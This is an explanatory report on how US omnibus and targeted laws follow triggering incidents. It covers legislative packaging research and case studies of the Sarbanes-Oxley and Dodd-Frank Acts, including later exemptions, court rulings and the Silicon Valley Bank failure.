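# Omnibus and Targeted Laws Written After an Incident, from Finance to Frontier AI

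## What omnibus and targeted laws are, and how an incident leads to one or the other

An omnibus law is a single statute that combines many measures on different subjects, often taken from several earlier bills. A targeted law deals with one problem. Legislatures pass both kinds after a triggering incident, meaning a scandal, accident or attack that puts a subject on their agenda. A targeted law passed this way usually addresses the particular failure the incident exposed. The US Congress has passed omnibus or targeted laws after accounting frauds, a banking crisis, terrorist attacks and air crashes. In 2026 it has bills of both kinds before it on frontier AI, a term that covers the most capable AI models and the companies that train them.

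A bill's title is not a reliable sign of whether it is omnibus, since sponsors may call a bill whatever they like and some of the largest packages do not carry the label. In *Hitching a Ride*, a book on omnibus bills in Congress, Krutz (2001) therefore counts a major bill as omnibus if it spans at least three of 19 broad policy areas, or at least ten of 224 narrower subtopics, and is also more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. By that test, 242 of the 1,180 major bills between 1949 and 1994 were omnibus bills. The threshold of three policy areas is a convention, but when Krutz raised it to five, the increase in omnibus bills over the decades looked much the same.

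Two other uses of the word "omnibus" cause confusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Examples of Legislative Provisions in Annual Appropriations Acts* describes an omnibus appropriations act as a spending act that covers agencies and accounts normally divided among two or more of the regular annual acts. Such an act may contain nothing but spending. Privacy lawyers call a law "omnibus" when it sets general rules for all sectors, as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does. They contrast it with the American practice of writing separate privacy statutes for health records, credit reports and so on. A general privacy law has a single subject and need not combine separate measures, so "comprehensive law" is the better name.

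### Breadth and reach

A law's breadth is the number of subjects it covers. Its reach is how far each of its duties extends (whom it binds, what it forbids, what the penalty is). A broad law doesn't necessarily have great reach. For example, a 500-page act that required a dozen agencies to study AI in farming, schools, courts and hospitals would bind no company. A one-sentence statute that forbade anyone to train an AI model above a set amount of computing power would reach much further, though it would cover only one subject.

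The meaning of "targeted" also shifts in policy writing on AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the request of California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include "targeted interventions" in their first principle. The word there refers to the fit between a duty and a risk, and doesn't imply a short bill. They describe the principles as a package, and its instruments include disclosure, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and adverse event reporting.

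### From incident to statute

The best-known account of how a subject reaches the agenda is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists work on, and politics, such as elections and the national mood. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. Someone with a proposal, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, then has a short time to connect it to the problem. Kingdon used the term "focusing events" for crises and disasters that draw attention to a problem, and Thomas Birkland defined the term more precisely in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland's focusing events are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that greater harm is possible, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers. This timing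 weakens groups that would normally keep the subject quiet, because they have no head start.

*Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles* (McDonnell, 2013) explains the shift of attention in finance partly by availability bias, the tendency to give recent and vivid events too much weight. In ordinary times the public ignores financial rules, and well-organised industry groups have most of the influence. After a crash the public starts paying attention, and politicians want at least to appear responsive. Scholars disagree about whether laws written after a crash are worse than others.

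Attention to an incident fades faster than lawyers can draft a bill, so sponsors use text that already exists. The political scientists Andreu Casas Salleras, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson describe one case in LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. In the 1960s Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill on car safety made no progress in committee. The next year the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill with much of the same language and got it passed as the motor vehicle safety act of 1966. The Yale law professor Roberta Romano criticizes this practice. According to the summary of her argument in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were relabeled older proposals. If crisis laws come about this way, the incident determines when Congress acts much more than what it enacts.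 The number of existing proposals would probably also affect a law's breadth, with a field that has one finished bill more likely to get a targeted law than a field that has thirty.

Each House and Senate committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects. A bill that fits within one committee's jurisdiction can move by itself, but when a bill involves many committees, someone has to coordinate them, usually the party leaders. Krutz illustrates the difference with two trade laws. In 1930 the Smoot-Hawley tariff passed through a single standing committee in the House. The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988, which leaders assembled from scores of bills, crossed the jurisdictions of 14 House committees and nine Senate committees.

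When many committees are involved, members bargain over additions, and each addition may bring votes. The 1930 tariff passed its final votes by 222 to 153 in the House and 44 to 42 in the Senate. The 1988 act passed by 376 to 45 and 85 to 11. Much else changed in those 58 years, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Krutz found that margins as wide as those in 1988 are common for omnibus bills, since nearly every member wants something in them.

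Finally, the measure either passes alone or is included in a must-pass bill, which Congress has to enact, such as the annual defence authorisation or a bill that funds the government. A provision carried by a bill on a different subject is called a rider. Reynolds and Hanson (2023), in *Just How Unorthodox?*, describe spending packages as both carrot and stick, because they usually contain something each member favours, and if they fail, the government may shut down and voters may blame the members. The 2017 package combined 11 of the 12 regular spending bills with other measures, including an act on miners' health benefits and another on a land exchange in Alaska. Such packages are routine, and the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* shows that all but two of the regular spending bills enacted for fiscal years 2012 to 2024 passed inside omnibus measures.

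### Why leaders build packages

On Krutz's account, an omnibus bill has a nucleus, which most members support or think unavoidable, and attachments, which get little scrutiny because debate focuses on the nucleus. Leaders use such bills to get past opposition inside Congress and the president's veto. By 1982, an airport programme had been stuck for two years, partly because of disputes over its direction and partly because nine committees claimed jurisdiction over it. Leaders attached it to a popular tax bill. The chairman of the House aviation subcommittee, who expected hostile amendments otherwise, called this "a good way to do it." A few years later, President Reagan promised to veto a bill to renew the Small Business Administration, which he wanted to abolish. Congress packaged the renewal with measures he wanted, and he signed it.

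Vote trading works the same way. A project that benefits one district would lose a vote on its own, so members with such projects support one another's, and combining the projects in one bill keeps members from backing out of the deal.

To see which bills get a place, Krutz took 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them, or 16 percent, to omnibus bills, and 98 percent of those became law. Of the bills left to go alone, 28 percent did. Krutz then estimated how much various factors changed a bill's chance of attachment, holding the others constant. For a bill that would otherwise have had an even chance:

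| Factor | Largest change in the probability of attachment (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The president opposes the bill | +39 |
| Jurisdiction over its subject is more scattered among committees (by one standard deviation) | +36 |
| Members of Congress oppose the bill | +30 |
| The bill is on the majority party's agenda | +27 |
| The bill distributes benefits to particular districts | +23 |
| Different parties control Congress and the White House | +17 |
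| The bill is more prominent (by one standard deviation) | −44 |

These are upper limits, because few bills start from even odds. The last row matters most for laws that follow an incident. Members and presidents want a say on prominent measures, and leaders who hid one in a package would risk a revolt. Because an incident makes its own remedy prominent, the headline reform after a scandal is more likely to pass alone or become the core of a package than to pass as a rider on another bill. Sponsors of lesser related proposals, meanwhile, look for a bill to attach them to.

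Combining bills into a package reduces scrutiny. When asked what was in the spending package of October 1998, Senator Robert Byrd replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." Writing in 2014 for a London School of Economics (LSE) blog, Hanson calculated that the number of recorded votes on amendments falls to 29 percent of the usual level when the Senate debates an omnibus spending package instead of separate bills. Despite the fewer floor votes, Reynolds and Hanson found a fairly decentralised, if informal, process when they used interviews and text analysis to study the non-spending bills attached to such packages. The committees responsible for a subject could still keep a measure out, ordinary members could get measures in, and approval was bipartisan. Krutz found that leaders had more control, but the findings differ partly because he counted omnibus bills of every type.

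### How small bills become law inside larger ones

A bill can become law without passing under its own number if its text is included in another bill that passes. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) calls such bills hitchhikers and identifies them with software that works much like plagiarism detection. Scholars had long counted only the bills that passed under their own numbers. In a typical Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills and some 300 become law that way. Over two decades of lawmaking, about half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers. That estimate is probably low, since it covers only whole bills absorbed within the same Congress. More Senate bills became law inside House bills than on their own, partly because the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House. Counting hitchhikers also doubled the number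 of members with at least one successful bill, and the newly counted members were more often from the minority party.

Krutz's 16 percent is much lower than half because it is a share of all bills seriously considered, most of which failed. Of the bills that succeeded, roughly 500 passed as attachments and 750 passed alone, so about two in five were attachments.

The practice has grown since. *Where Bills Die in the U.S. Senate* (Volden and Wiseman, 2024) tracks the roughly 550 Senate bills in each Congress that got past committee. The number that became law inside larger packages rose from 36 in the 2017–19 Congress to 102 in the 2021–23 Congress. *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes*, a study by Volden, Wiseman and colleagues covering 30 years, finds that more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own. In an extreme case, Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska introduced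 59 bills in 2023–25. None became law on its own, and 11 did inside other bills, several of them in the annual defence act (Volden and Wiseman, 2025, *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*).

A narrow proposal can become law as part of a broad statute. Whether it passes then depends on the broader bill, but its effect still depends mainly on its own wording. A bill officially recorded as dead may therefore be in force under another name, so anyone tracing what came of an incident has to search for the bill's text as well as its number.

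More than forty American state constitutions restrict omnibus laws with a single-subject rule. California's provides that a statute "shall embrace but one subject, which shall be expressed in its title". The rule is meant to prevent vote trading across unrelated matters and to keep unexpected provisions from passing unread. Courts tend to interpret "subject" broadly, so legislatures can still pass large acts on a single theme. The rule limits only a law's breadth, so a one-subject law can still be very severe. The federal Constitution has no such rule for Congress.

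### Content, durability and side effects

We can ask of any omnibus or targeted law what it contained, how long its parts lasted, and what unintended effects it had.

A law's content is the easiest to observe because the enacted text is public. The text shows whom each provision binds, what it requires, who enforces it, and how much of the law is delegation, meaning that it instructs an agency to write the detailed rules. Comparing the text with earlier bills shows how much of it predates the incident.

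Durability is how long a provision stays in force and in use. Congress may repeal a provision or let it lapse under a sunset clause, which sets an expiry date. Courts may narrow it, and regulators may exempt so many firms that it has little effect. Measuring durability therefore requires tracking amendments, court rulings and enforcement. Each provision has to be tracked separately, because an omnibus law can lose two of its parts and keep thirty. The enforcement record matters because a targeted law can stay in force for decades without anyone bringing a case under it.

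Side effects, good or bad, are consequences outside the drafters' stated purpose, and they are the hardest to establish. That purpose is usually recorded in the act's findings or in committee reports, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the law, because the incident itself changes behaviour. Investors grow wary after a fraud, and airlines review their training after a crash, whether or not Congress acts. The most convincing evidence compares people or firms that the law covers with similar ones that it leaves out, such as companies just above and just below a size threshold. When a law covers everyone at once, researchers may only be able to compare outcomes before and after it, which cannot separate the law's effect from the incident's.

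## The Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron and WorldCom

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed how American public companies keep, check and publish their accounts. Congress passed it after accounting frauds brought down Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Its eleven titles cover auditors, company boards, disclosure, pension plans, whistleblowers and crime, so it is an omnibus law, although nearly all of it concerns corporate fraud.

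### From Enron's collapse to the president's signature

Enron admitted in the autumn of 2001 that it had overstated its earnings, and it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. Ten congressional committees then held more than forty hearings about it. In the House, Michael Oxley's Financial Services Committee wrote a bill that the Republican majority moved through floor debate in a day, and it passed on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. In the Democratic-controlled Senate, Banking Committee chairman Paul Sarbanes spent several months on a stricter bill. By the time his committee approved it, interest in Enron had faded. According to *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005), the bill seemed stalled, and the majority leader could hope at best for a vote sometime after the August recess.

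The WorldCom scandal broke on 26 June. The company had booked $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments. The Senate took up Sarbanes's bill within two weeks and passed it 97 to 0 on 15 July. WorldCom went bankrupt on 21 July, and two days later the S&P 500 share index hit a low more than a third below its level a year earlier. On 25 July the House approved the final text 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, according to Voteview's *107th Congress > House > Vote 854* (2002) and *107th Congress > Senate > Vote 572* (2002). President Bush signed it on 30 July, less than five weeks after the WorldCom news.

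Earlier votes had been much closer than those final ones. In April a proposal to make executives certify their companies' accounts failed in Oxley's committee by 29 votes to 30, and the Democrats' substitute bill, which included the proposal, lost on the House floor by 202 to 219. Three months later almost every Republican voted for a law with a certification rule and many other provisions that the House bill had left out. Enron had led Congress to take up the subject, and the WorldCom scandal then determined which of two existing bills prevailed.

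### What the act contained

The act's largest creation is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit corporation that polices auditors. Congress created it in direct response to the failures of Arthur Andersen, which had audited both Enron and WorldCom. Until then, auditors had been subject only to state licensing rules and a part-time body that the audit firms dominated (Coates and Srinivasan, *SOX after Ten Years*, 2014). Congress delegated the writing of auditing standards to the board, which also registers and inspects every firm that audits a public company and punishes misconduct. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and no more than two of its five members may be accountants (Congressional Research Service, *Corporate Accountability*, 2002). Public companies fund the board through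 a fee, so it does not depend on Congress's annual spending bills. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, appoints the members and approves the board's rules and budget.

The ideas behind the act's rules on auditor independence predated the scandals. Section 201 forbids an audit firm to sell its audit clients services such as bookkeeping, computer-system design, valuation and legal advice, on the theory that a firm with a large consulting contract will go easy on the client's books. Congress had considered the idea in the 1970s. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman under President Clinton, spent years trying to ban such services, but in November 2000 he had to settle for a partial ban and disclosure of the fees. Levitt and his former chief accountant then advised the Democrats who drafted the Senate bill. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the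 Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) notes that the act's list includes two services he had failed to ban. Section 301 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee (the directors who hire and supervise the auditor) to be independent of management. The stock exchanges had already adopted much the same rule in 1999, with exemptions that the SEC removed when it carried out the act.

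The executive certification requirement was a response to Enron, though it built on existing duties. Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify that each annual and quarterly report is accurate and that they have evaluated the company's controls. Before the Act, both officers already signed the annual report and were liable for knowing fraud. President Bush had proposed a certification rule in March 2002 as part of a ten-point plan, and the SEC had imposed one on the largest companies that June.

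Section 404 deals with internal controls, the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate and guard against theft. A 1977 law against foreign bribery already required adequate controls. Section 404(a) added a requirement that managers assess them every year, and section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to that assessment by testing the controls and reporting on them. A company with weak controls must tell investors about them.

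The act's smaller provisions match the frauds most closely. Executives at Enron, WorldCom and two other scandal-hit companies had borrowed from their own firms, in some cases hundreds of millions of dollars, and section 402 bans such loans. Both chambers' bills had only required companies to disclose them, and the ban came from a Senate floor amendment that nobody debated. Section 401 requires companies to disclose off-balance-sheet deals, which Enron had used to hide debt. Section 306 stops executives from trading company shares while employees cannot trade those in their retirement accounts, as had happened at Enron. Because Andersen's staff had shredded Enron papers, the act also created new crimes of destroying evidence. Romano's charge that Congress relabelled older proposals therefore fits the rules on consulting and audit committees well but hardly fits the loan ban, which had played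 no part in policy debates before the scandals.

### The evidence for the governance rules

Romano's larger complaint is that research did not support the act's rules on corporate governance. She examined four of them: independent audit committees, the consulting ban, the loan ban and executive certification. She could count studies of the first two, most of which measured the quality of a company's accounts. They used signs such as restatements (corrections of published accounts) or "abnormal accruals", the gap between a company's accounting adjustments and those a statistical model predicts. A large gap may mean that managers are manipulating profits.

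Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found no benefit from complete independence and one gave inconsistent results. Five found a benefit, but Romano judged three of those unreliable. A few studies found that a director with financial expertise helped, yet the act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one. Of 25 studies on consulting, 19 suggested that the ban was unnecessary. Most of the 19 found no link between consulting fees and audit quality, and three found that audits were better when consulting fees were higher. The result of the best-known study supporting the ban disappeared when other researchers refined its model.

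Evidence on the other two rules was thin. One study of executive loans found that most of the loans helped managers buy their company's shares, which is supposed to align their interests with those of shareholders. Two studies of share prices around the SEC's certification order reached different conclusions about whether certification gave investors new information. Romano recommended making all four rules optional and requiring a periodic review of any law passed in an emergency. She later generalised the argument into an "iron law" of financial regulation.

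Romano's count is good evidence that Congress did not check the research. Enough of it was circulating in 2002 to give legislators pause, though she grants that much of it came later. The count is weaker evidence that the rules do nothing. The studies compared companies that had chosen independent committees with companies that had not, and well-run companies may choose differently from badly run ones, a problem Romano acknowledges. A small study can also miss a real effect, especially on something as rare as major fraud. And because the four rules leave out the PCAOB, section 404 and the new crimes, counting studies of them cannot show whether the whole act works. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the drafting was uneven but thought corporate governance had improved, and noted that there was not yet conclusive data on costs and benefits.

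Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers, most of them written after Romano's article. Financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002. The direct costs were heavy, particularly for small companies, but fell over time. In surveys, company officers and investors generally did not regard the act as a serious problem, and some thought its benefits exceeded its costs. Coates and Srinivasan also rejected the criticism, which Romano shared, that the act had moved corporate law from the states to the federal government. Apart from the audit committee rules and a loan ban that they considered fairly weak, the act had mostly required companies to disclose information. They reached no conclusion on whether it did more good than harm.

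The act's effects are hard to isolate because it covered nearly every public company at once, and in the same years the stock exchanges tightened their own rules and Andersen collapsed. Even the fall in consulting has more than one possible cause. Non-audit work dropped from almost 51 percent of the fees that audit clients paid in 2002 to about 21 percent in 2005, but four of the five largest audit firms had already spun off their consulting arms by 2001.

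Costs are also much easier to measure than benefits, because companies record their audit fees but no one can count the frauds the act may have prevented. Coates and Srinivasan thought that estimating the benefits was at least ten times harder than estimating the direct costs, and perhaps beyond what researchers could do. Share prices do not settle the matter either, because studies of how they moved as the bill advanced gave inconsistent results, and the market's recovery after the final text appeared was gone by October. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that researchers who began with strong views for or against the act had found little reason to change them.

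### Section 404(b), a duty that covers fewer and fewer companies

Congress has never repealed section 404(b), but lawmakers and regulators have repeatedly exempted more companies from it. Most exemptions depend on a company's public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Year | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | SEC | The duty takes effect for companies with a float of $75 million or more. The SEC postpones it for smaller ones, and does so again several times |
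| 2007 | PCAOB | A new auditing standard lets auditors concentrate on the main risks and do less testing |
| 2010 | Congress, in the Dodd-Frank Act | Companies with a float under $75 million become permanently exempt |
| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | "Emerging growth companies", meaning newly public firms with revenue under $1 billion (now $1.235 billion), become exempt for up to five years |
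| 2020 | SEC | Companies with revenue under $100 million become exempt if their float is below $700 million |
| 2026 | SEC (proposal) | Companies would be exempt if their float was under $2 billion or they had reported to the SEC for less than five years |

The 2007 standard reduced the work without exempting anyone. In a large SEC survey, most respondents reported savings of 25 percent or more a year. Congress then told the SEC to study whether companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million also needed relief. According to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), the staff found in April 2011 that costs had fallen significantly and recommended keeping the rule's scope unchanged. Congress passed the exemption for emerging growth companies a year later. In 2020 the SEC argued that part of the cost is fixed and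 so burdens small companies most, and that a firm without much revenue must divert money from hiring or investment to pay it. The standard example was biotechnology firms, which may spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, studied the cost in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). It followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, when some companies were already preparing. A separate regression on 96 companies, controlling for revenue, found that those under the rule paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. The sample does not represent all public companies, but other studies also found increases. Such a sum is trivial for a large company, but one exempt biotechnology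 company expected its audit bill to double, from $500,000 to $1 million, if it lost its status.

It is harder to tell whether exemption makes accounts less reliable. GAO randomly sampled 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt companies, 41 (73 percent) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 non-exempt companies (59 percent). But every company in the sample had restated its accounts, so the figures do not show whether exempt companies make accounting errors more often.

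In SEC data for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, an average of 2.5 percent of small exempt companies issued a material restatement each year, slightly less than the 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies under the rule. The rate was 4 percent for emerging growth companies, which are also exempt, but they are younger and may make more mistakes whether or not an auditor tests their controls. GAO also cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to restate, which found that auditors had reported weak controls in time in only 34 percent of cases. Attestation seems to catch some problems but miss most, and nobody has shown whether that is worth an extra $219,000 to a small company.

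The SEC's proposal of 19 May 2026 would be the largest cut so far to the attestation requirement. In *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the SEC estimates that 80.8 percent of public companies would need no attestation, up from somewhat more than half today, but that these companies account for only 6.5 percent of total public float. The SEC argues that reporting costs have helped to shrink the number of public companies and that lighter rules would persuade more firms to go public and stay public.

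Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a comment letter that Congress had meant the 2012 exemption to be temporary and for new companies, but the proposal would make exemption the permanent default. He also doubted that Congress had given the SEC the power to exempt so many companies. The proposal was still pending in late November, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) forecast final rules in early 2027.

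### The audit board in court and in Congress

Opponents of the PCAOB have tried to abolish it. The Free Enterprise Fund, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the board had executive power but was too far from the president's control because the SEC could dismiss its members only for misconduct. The act has no clause to keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part, so the plaintiffs hoped to invalidate the whole law. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down only the members' protection from dismissal and left the board and the rest of the act in force.

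Congress has come close to abolishing the PCAOB once, in 2025. That May, the House passed a large budget package with a provision that would have moved the board's work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian advised in June that the provision broke the rules for budget bills, and the Senate left it out. A 2013 House bill that would have barred the board from requiring companies to change audit firms at set intervals died in the Senate.

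The SEC, meanwhile, has used its own powers to change the PCAOB. In January 2026 it cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent, to $362.1 million, and the board chairman's pay by 52 percent (SEC, 2026). Eight days later it named a new chairman and three other new members (SEC, 2026). It then began hiring for its own enforcement group to pursue violations of auditing standards. The National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) described the hiring as a possible sign that the PCAOB would no longer be the main enforcer of those standards.

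Under its new leadership, the board has proposed withdrawing some of the quality control standards it adopted in 2024, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also plans to close the office that represents investors, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. The board still pursues enforcement, and in November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct, according to Prickett (2026) in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Coates and Srinivasan called the board durable in 2014, when its budget was about $180 million. Even after the cut, its budget is twice that. The board has therefore lasted, but how strictly it polices auditors depends on who runs the SEC.

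### The obstruction crimes, from shredded papers to fish and a riot

When Andersen's employees shredded the Enron papers, federal law made it a crime to persuade someone else to destroy evidence but did not clearly cover the person who did the shredding. Congress closed this gap with two sections of the Act. Section 802 punishes anyone who destroys or falsifies "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Section 1102 punishes anyone who corruptly destroys a record, document or object to keep it out of an official proceeding, and its second clause covers anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" such a proceeding. Each crime carries up to 20 years in prison. The SEC writes rules and grants exemptions under section 404(b), but no agency does so under these two sections, so prosecutors decided how broadly to apply the wording until a case reached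 the Supreme Court.

The first such case began in 2007, when an officer inspected John Yates's fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico, measured 72 red grouper below the legal length of 20 inches and told Yates to bring them back to port. Yates had his crew throw them overboard and replace them with larger fish. Prosecutors charged him under section 802, arguing that a fish is a "tangible object", and a jury convicted him. In *Yates v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. The lead opinion held that in a law about financial fraud the phrase means an object used to record or preserve information, such as a hard drive. Justice Kagan wrote for the dissenters that a fish is a tangible object in ordinary English, and that if the law was too broad, Congress should narrow it.

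Section 1102 became far more important after a crowd broke into the Capitol on 6 January 2021 and interrupted the count of the electoral votes. The count is an official proceeding, so prosecutors used the section's second clause against more than 300 people. One of them, a Pennsylvania police officer named Joseph Fischer, challenged the charge, and the Supreme Court ruled for him by six to three in *Fischer v. United States* (2024). It held that the clause covers only impairing, or attempting to impair, the records, documents, objects or other things used in a proceeding. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the government's reading would have turned a remedy for document shredding into a 20-year felony that could reach ordinary protesters and lobbyists. Justice Barrett, dissenting, accepted that Congress probably did not have a riot in mind in 2002 but thought the words it chose plainly covered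 one.

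## The Dodd-Frank Act after the 2008 financial crisis

The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act, which President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, was the broadest overhaul of American financial regulation since the 1930s. While Sarbanes-Oxley deals almost entirely with corporate fraud, Dodd-Frank's sixteen titles cover bank supervision, the winding-up of failed financial firms, hedge funds, insurance, derivatives, credit ratings, executive pay, mortgages and consumer protection. Title XV, "Miscellaneous Provisions", also requires reporting on Congolese minerals and coal mine safety. According to Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long and Sarbanes-Oxley is 66.

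### How Congress built the package

When American house prices fell after 2006, losses on risky mortgages spread to banks and other firms that held securities backed by them. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent the insurer AIG $85 billion to keep it from going bankrupt too. Congress approved $700 billion for further rescues. The Treasury published a reform plan in summer 2009. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, House committees then worked on separate bills, which Barney Frank, chairman of the Financial Services Committee, merged into one.

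The page counts in LLSDC's *Dodd-Frank Legislative History* show how fast the package grew. An October 2009 draft, which dealt only with financial stability, had 253 pages. Frank's merged bill had 1,279 on 2 December and 1,705 when the House passed it nine days later. (The final act looks shorter because Congress prints bills with wide spacing.) One late addition was a mortgage-lending bill that the House had passed separately in May. Congress had appointed a commission to investigate the causes of the crisis but, as American Action Forum's *A Decade of Dodd-Frank* points out, began legislating without waiting for its findings. The commission reported in January 2011, six months after the act was signed.

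The House approved the final text by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39, with only three Republicans in favour in each chamber. Those margins were narrow for an omnibus law, and Dodd-Frank's many opponents took control of the House six months later.

The Dodd-Frank Act left out some of the crisis's main causes. Romano (2014), in *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, notes that the act did not directly address Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies that the Treasury had to take over in 2008. It also did not deal explicitly with runs on "shadow banks", firms that borrow short-term and lend as banks do but hold no insured deposits.

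### Rules left to the agencies

Congress left many difficult questions to regulators. Section 941, for example, requires firms that turn mortgages into securities to keep at least 5 percent of the risk, unless the mortgages meet a safety standard that regulators were to define. In 2011 they proposed a standard with a 20 percent down payment. Legislators, the housing industry and consumer groups all lobbied against it. The final rule of 2014 required no down payment and generally let a borrower's debt payments reach 43 percent of income. Romano expected the 5 percent requirement to apply rarely, because few mortgages would fall outside such a loose standard.

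The act required regulators to write nearly 400 rules, most of them with deadlines. The law firm Davis Polk counted them each July, in its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016).

| Date | Required rules finished | Deadlines passed | Of these, still without a final rule |
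|---|---|---|---|
| July 2012 | 123 of 398 (31%) | 221 | 136 (62%) |
| July 2013 | 158 of 398 (40%) | 279 | 172 (62%) |
| July 2014 | 208 of 398 (52%) | 280 | 127 (45%) |
| July 2016 | 274 of 390 (70%) | 271 | 61 (23%) |

These figures understate the delays because the last column omits rules that agencies finished late, even by two years. Six years after the signing, a fifth of the rules had not even been proposed. Progress varied by agency. By mid-2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most derivatives, had finished 50 of its 60 rules, the bank regulators 70 of 135 and the SEC 42 of 95, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). The SEC did not finish its rule on recovering executives' bonuses after accounting errors until 2022.

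The workload and lobbying explain much of the delay, and litigation added to it. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down an SEC rule to help shareholders nominate company directors, even though the act expressly authorised it. The court found the SEC's cost-benefit analysis inadequate, although the agency had worked on the idea for more than a decade. Most of the other rules were new, and agencies had a year or two to write them.

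Romano suspects that Congress delegated so much to avoid blame, since legislators can take credit for acting and criticise the agency if a rule fails. That motive is plausible but hard to prove, and some details, such as how much collateral a given derivative needs, change too often to be fixed in a statute. Delegation also made parts of the act easier to loosen, because an agency can amend its own rules but only Congress can change a number written into the statute.

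### The swaps push-out rule

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate, an oil price or a borrower's default. Section 716 required banks with federal deposit insurance to move, or "push out", much of their swaps dealing into separately funded affiliates, so that insured deposits would not back it. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who chaired the Agriculture Committee and faced a primary challenger from the left, proposed this in April 2010. Fed chairman Ben Bernanke and former chairman Paul Volcker objected. In the final negotiations, Congress let banks keep interest-rate and currency swaps, which made up most of the market.

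Section 716 was due to take effect in July 2013, but regulators gave the large banks until July 2015. In October 2013 the House passed a bill to repeal most of the section. The New York Times had reported that spring that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. The Senate never voted on the bill. In December 2014 congressional leaders added its main provisions to a $1.1 trillion spending bill needed to keep the government open, which the House passed by 219 to 206. Banks now have to push out only swaps based on certain complex asset-backed securities. Congress thus removed most of the rule before the largest banks had to comply, using a rider that was unlikely to pass the Senate on its own.

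### The $50 billion threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank put every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision by the Fed. These companies had to undergo annual stress tests (calculations of how they would fare in a severe recession), limit their exposure to any one counterparty, and write "living wills" for their own liquidation. The threshold covered regional banks with fairly ordinary businesses, and Frank himself later called it too low. Congress raised it in a separate act in May 2018, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. Unlike the swaps repeal, this change had substantial Democratic support and was debated on its own.

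The 2018 act immediately exempted banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter standards. It stopped applying the standards automatically to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but let the Fed impose them case by case or by rule. In 2019 the Fed used that discretion to sort large banks into four categories, with fairly light requirements for the lowest.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It invested much of the new money in long-term bonds, whose market value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 percent of its deposits exceeded the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, after the bank disclosed a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew $42 billion and asked for about $100 billion more for the next morning. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

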